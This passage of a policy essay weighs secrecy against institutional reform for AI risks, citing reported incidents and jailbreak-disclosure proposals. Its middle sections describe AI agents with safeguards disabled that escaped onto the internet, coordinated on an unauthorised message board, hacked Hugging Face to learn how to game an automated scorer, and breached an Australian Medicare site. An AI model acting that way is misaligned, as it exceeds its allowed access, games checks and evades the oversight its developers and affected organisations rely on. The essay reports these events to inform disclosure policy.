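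The usual precautions are to define the danger narrowly, let courts review each decision, and make the power expire unless legislators renew it. The section of the Patriot Act behind the phone records programme had an expiry date, but Congress extended it several times while the public and many legislators did not know how the agency was using it. For an expiry date to be an effective check, an independent body would have to publish, before each renewal vote, how often officials had used the power, against whom and with what result.

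## Which strategy does more, and when does each need the other?

The phone records programme shows that secrecy can hide how officials use a power. Secrecy can also stop legislators from creating a power they need. Legislators have to believe that the danger is serious before they give a regulator authority over AI models. The best evidence is often an accident or a failed test that a company would rather keep quiet, sometimes for good reasons. Restricting publication therefore conflicts with reform when it hides this evidence.

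Suhas Subramanyam, a congressman from Virginia, ran into this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He believed the breach was unprecedented but said he couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

Institutional reform and restricted publication need not conflict much. Legislators mostly need to know how often something goes wrong, how much harm it does and how long the repair takes, whereas an attacker needs the method for causing the failure. A company can often publish what legislators need and withhold the method. This is harder when knowing that a weakness exists would help an attacker find it, or when nobody can check the company's claim without seeing the method. In the second case, an independent expert can examine the evidence privately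 and tell the public whether the claim is true.

Restriction can also help reform by holding off attackers while a regulator hires staff or a law takes effect. Anthropic began restricting Mythos in April 2026. That August, the European Commission gained the power to inspect models, and an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test. Four months was long enough only because legislators had passed the AI Act two years earlier. Laws usually take at least a year, and a lead in AI often lasts only months, so restriction is more likely to cover the last stage of a reform than all of it.

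Restriction needs capable institutions in turn, because somebody has to decide who may see a secret and get it to them safely.

### Why selective sharing often fails

Shapiro and Siegel doubt that governments can share information with only the right experts effectively while the weaknesses are still unknown, though doing so seems to offer the benefits of openness without the danger. Somebody has to match the information with people who have the skill to use it, and there are two ways to do this.

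One way to share restricted information is to let outside researchers ask for what they need. The US Census Bureau publishes its questionnaires, so an economist can see what data it holds and apply to use the confidential records. But security agencies don't publish a similar guide to what they know, so an outside expert can't tell what to ask for.

The other way is for officials to approach the experts, but they have to know which experts are relevant and what those experts need. The managers of the US border fingerprint system had never thought of the weakness that outside researchers found in it, so they had no reason to consult anybody about it. Officials may also fail to realise that they need information. Alaska's main telephone exchange is in Seattle, and Seattle officials did not understand its importance until outside analysts pointed it out.

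Selective sharing works better once someone has found a specific weakness, because the target's owner is an obvious person to tell. The government still needs a secure way to pass the information on. In 2004 President Bush ordered agencies to prioritize exchanging information that could prevent terrorist attacks. Three years later, officials were still struggling to simplify the labels that obstructed this exchange, and new rules in 2008 continued to let agencies invent their own markings.

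AI risks also differ in whether someone is clearly responsible for dealing with them. The OpenBSD operating system has known maintainers, so Anthropic knew whom to tell about a flaw in it, but nobody maintains society's defences against a model that can deceive its overseers. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024 that it was unclear who was responsible for some of these newer risks. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending reports on hacking and biology to the agencies that specialise in them, and having independent experts advise the government on what developers should report. Those experts could help officials who don't yet know what to ask, though the government would still have to choose the right experts.

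### What 186 security officials thought

Shapiro and Siegel's survey suggests that many officials doubted the value of the secrecy they worked under. The researchers wrote to 510 former students of a US homeland security centre, and 186 replied. Although 67% had seen restrictive labels spread, 60% said that changes in information control had made society either no safer from terrorism or less safe.

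One local government emergency planner often couldn't get the specific information they needed, and thought the lack of it wouldn't deter a terrorist. About nine in ten respondents said they would give at least a little weight to the chance that independent analysis would reduce a weakness.

These answers are opinions and do not measure how many attacks secrecy prevented. People who went back to study security policy may also think about it differently from other officials. But the answers come from people who handled the information and had no obvious reason to understate the benefits of their own agencies' rules.

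Fear of blame may explain part of the secrecy. 53% of respondents thought a political backlash was very likely if officials released information about a weakness and somebody then attacked it. Keeping quiet is less risky for an official, because the public may never learn that anyone knew about the weakness. This fear is an institutional constraint, and one possible reform would be to have a panel make such decisions under published rules, so that no single official took the blame for a reasonable disclosure that turned out badly.

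### A ten-year comparison

The following example, with invented numbers, uses the same four factors as the earlier formula for counting attacks. There are 1,000 groups with a motive, 1% of them try each year, 10% of those have the know-how, and 20% of their attacks succeed:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or 2.0 over ten years

Suppose that restriction halves the share with the know-how for three years, after which the know-how is no longer secret. It prevents 0.1 attacks a year, or 0.3 in all. Reform takes four years to come into force and then halves the attackers' chance of success. It also prevents 0.1 attacks a year, but for six years, or 0.6 in all. The two strategies work at different times, so together they prevent 0.9.

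But if secrecy hides the evidence that legislators need, it may delay the reform. If the delay is three years, the reform is in force only for the last three years and prevents 0.3 attacks. Restriction prevents another 0.3, for a total of 0.6, which is no more than reform alone would have prevented. Because both strategies prevent 0.1 attacks a year in this example, restriction is worth adding only if it delays reform for less time than the secret lasts.

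The answer also depends on which period matters most. Over the first four years, restriction prevents 0.3 of the expected 0.8 attacks, and reform prevents none. Someone who expects most of the danger in the next few years should therefore care more about restriction, or about reforms that take effect quickly.

Campaigning for reform may also alert attackers. If the campaign raises the number of attempts by a quarter for all ten years, there will be 0.25 attacks a year before the reform and 0.125 a year after it. The total is 1.75 attacks, so the reform prevents only 0.25. If the campaign alerts nobody and the reform deters a quarter of attempts once it is in force, the yearly rate falls to 0.075 and the reform prevents 0.75. If both effects occur, it prevents about 0.44.

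| Strategy | Prevented in the first 4 years | Prevented in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reform alone | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Both, but secrecy delays reform by three years | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Reform alone, and the campaign raises attempts by a quarter | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Reform alone, and it deters a quarter of attempts once in force | 0 | 0.75 |

The number is negative because the campaign causes 0.2 extra attacks before the reform can prevent any. Over ten years, the campaign would have to raise attempts by about 43% to cancel the reform's whole benefit.

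### Which numbers are unknown for AI?

Some of the missing numbers don't affect which strategy does more. If 10,000 groups had a motive instead of 1,000, every result would be ten times as large, but the order of the strategies would stay the same. Changing the starting values for attempts, know-how and success wouldn't change the order either. These numbers determine whether either strategy is worth adopting, while the choice between the strategies depends on how much each one reduces its factor and for how long.

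The duration is the easiest part to estimate for AI. Open-weight models match restricted ones in hacking after four to seven months, so three years is far too long an estimate for most restrictions on a model. A six-month restriction prevents only 0.05 attacks. A reform in force for six years could match that by cutting the attackers' chance of success by about 4%. A developer can keep some of the benefit by restricting each new model in turn. Some biological details may also stay secret for much longer. If a secret lasted all ten years, restriction would prevent 1.0 attacks, more than the reform does.

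Nobody has good estimates of the other quantities. Withholding a model may greatly reduce the number of capable hackers, but it may make little difference to a novice biologist who would fail anyway for lack of laboratory skill. No study has measured how much inspections or audits of AI developers reduce successful attacks. Nobody knows how many people a public campaign would prompt to try an attack, how many a new law would deter, or how long secrecy delays legislation.

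The example treats all attacks as equally harmful and leaves out accidents. Accidents probably strengthen the case for reform, because a model kept from outsiders can still cause harm during the developer's own tests.

### What the public learned about the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach was such an accident. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safeguards for the test. According to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the models had reached the open internet by 26 May 2026, and an internal team noticed. The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

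Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, eight weeks after the team had first noticed the models on the internet.

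In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what models could now do. It named one of the models involved and said it had privately told a software maker about a flaw the models had used, a practice called coordinated disclosure.

However, the first account, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, was partly wrong. Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, later concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they could already produce answers. The agents spent most of their effort getting the automated scorer to accept those answers as legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A regulator who relied on the first account might have told developers to guard their answer keys better, which would not have fixed the main problem.

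OpenAI admitted in its 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A section heading in the report states that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Neither fact would help an attacker much, but together they give legislators a specific problem to address: the lack of such safeguards during internal tests.

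Forlini notes that the report included neither the researchers' instructions to the agents nor any code, whereas Hugging Face had published some code in its own account in July. Leaving out code is reasonable if an attacker could reuse it, but leaving out the instructions is harder to justify because outsiders need them to judge how much the test itself encouraged the agents' behaviour. OpenAI did not respond when Forlini asked about this.

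### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI gave the two non-profits much more information than it gave the public. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators received about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including their reasoning, and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They state in their 91-page report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This makes the redactions more credible, because readers have the word of somebody who saw the full material.

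The arrangement also had the weaknesses Shapiro and Siegel would expect when the holder of a secret chooses the experts and what they see. OpenAI limited the investigation to the events of 7 to 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told the New York Times, in the article carried by The Indian Express, that the agents' earlier compromise of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. The investigators could study the records only at OpenAI's offices, and they learned some major facts on their last day there. There was so much material that they had to use AI to read it, and the AI often accepted the rogue agents' explanations too readily.

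The investigators also depend on companies for future access, and a footnote in their report mentions the need for strong working relationships. This is a reason to give investigators a legal right of access after a serious incident, though it doesn't show that they softened their findings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. It also suggests that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

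### Did disclosure lead to official action?

Several official actions followed OpenAI's disclosure, but the disclosure did not necessarily cause them. Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and that its inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role. If so, the disclosure did not prompt the inquiry, though it may have affected what the agency looked for.

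The timing of European action is also ambiguous. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, two days before OpenAI and the non-profits published their reports. OpenAI's July announcement could have influenced those questions, but the office had only just gained its powers and would probably have used them soon anyway. The questions it sent on 6 November are more clearly linked to the summer's breaches, because they were directly about AI incidents.

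There is more direct evidence of influence in Congress. Subramanyam said the breach could prompt legislation and called for mandatory reporting of incidents and containment failures. He co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor another bill that would create a way to shut down dangerous models. His statements show that disclosure gave supporters of reform an argument, but not that it won enough votes to pass a law.

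In the ten-year example, secrecy does the most harm when it delays a reform that would otherwise have passed. The breach is evidence that disclosure helps people argue for reform, but it isn't evidence of how many months sooner reform passes as a result.

### The delayed notice to Australia

OpenAI handled another incident much more slowly. Early on 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The company had asked the agent to research medical spending. The dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* come from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages that ministers released in November.

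OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after finding it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

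Some checking is sensible because a false report wastes the recipient's time, but OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning while it continued to investigate. Coordinated disclosure justifies keeping a weakness from the public, but not from the owner who has to repair it. By staying silent for those 29 days, OpenAI left the website exposed to anyone else who found the same weakness.

The government was slow too. OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia provides for security reports from the public, and staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI sent it. Officials did not clearly understand what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them two days before the public announcement, according to National Herald's *Albanese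 raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. A private report can protect people only if the recipient recognises its importance and passes it on.

The harm appears to have been small. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". A similar delay after a hospital breach could have done far more damage.

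Disclosure clearly caused some of the response in this case, because Australian agencies had not detected the breach themselves. The government closed the website, moved its data to a better-protected one, and set up a taskforce to review the incident and its own procedures. It also plans an AI safety law for 2027, and Information Age says the breach added to the case for it. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its intruder and could tell the public without waiting for OpenAI.

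A fixed deadline like California's 15 days, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report two weeks earlier than it did. But California's own rule would not have solved the problem, because it requires developers to tell the state, not a foreign agency whose website they have breached, and a minor breach may not count as a critical incident.

### Redactions in transparency laws

California's SB 53 also combines disclosure with restriction. Large developers may remove details from the risk plans they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it. New York's RAISE Act also allows redactions.

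Recording the reason for a redaction makes it harder to hide an embarrassing fact among the dangerous ones. If a company withholds a test result and an accident follows, an investigator will have a full document to compare with the public version. But the company decides what to remove, and California does not require an independent expert to approve the redactions in advance. Trade secrecy is also a much broader reason for redaction than public safety. A company could withhold the details of a weak safeguard because they would help competitors, even if they would not help attackers.

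One improvement, suggested by the investigation at OpenAI, is to let an outside reader see the full document and publish a short statement on whether the removed passages change its conclusions. For routine documents, the state could check a random sample. These readers would need to keep secrets safely, but the state would need far fewer of them than if it shared every document with every interested expert.

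In California, incident reports go to the state in confidence, and from 2027 the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary without naming the companies. Legislators can use the summary to learn how common a problem is without the details reaching an attacker. It will be less useful to customers who want to know which developer is careless.

### Reporting jailbreaks in confidence

Developers also need a private way to hear about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. Posting a working jailbreak online helps criminals as well as the developer, but telling nobody leaves the weakness in place for others to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers often have no good alternative to these.

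One study found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement still covers findings after the company fixes the flaw, unless the company consents to their release. It also doesn't clearly allow the researcher to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

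Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI tells people to email its safety team instead. When Barton-Cooper emailed the team evidence in October 2025 of a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, he received only an automated reply.

Legal risk may explain some of this reluctance. A written record of a danger could later help prove that the company was negligent, so a company may prefer not to acknowledge the danger. Developers also grade the seriousness of reports themselves, usually by unpublished criteria, and a low grade makes their safeguards look better.

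Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and organisations like his might gain work from a larger reporting system. Their complaints also rest partly on their own experience. But anyone can check whether a company offers a reporting channel, and not having one is a problem whatever the critics' motives.

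Anthropic has a more open channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5's hacking safeguards. Anyone can report one without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government suspended access to Fable 5, reportedly because of such a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why the rules for hacking are more open than those for weapons. If they are right, public evidence of a failure led to a better private channel. However, a leaked method for getting weapons instructions could do more lasting harm than a leaked hacking method, which would be a legitimate reason for stricter rules for weapons.

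Separate agreements with each developer are a serious weakness because a criminal needs only one model that a jailbreak works on. The same jailbreak might affect four developers' models when the researcher who found it may tell only one developer. If each of the other three has an even chance of finding it independently within a month, the chance that all four know about it by then is 1 in 8. If any of them doesn't know, criminals can move to that developer's model.

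Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose an independent clearinghouse. It would check who was submitting a report, grade the report by a common standard, warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a deadline for repairs, after which the researcher could publish an account of the work. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took, so that legislators could compare developers without seeing the jailbreaks.

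CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws in a similar way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. The clearinghouse would need strong security, since anyone who broke into it could steal working jailbreaks for many models. It would also need developers to cooperate, and FLARE-AI cannot make them answer a report.
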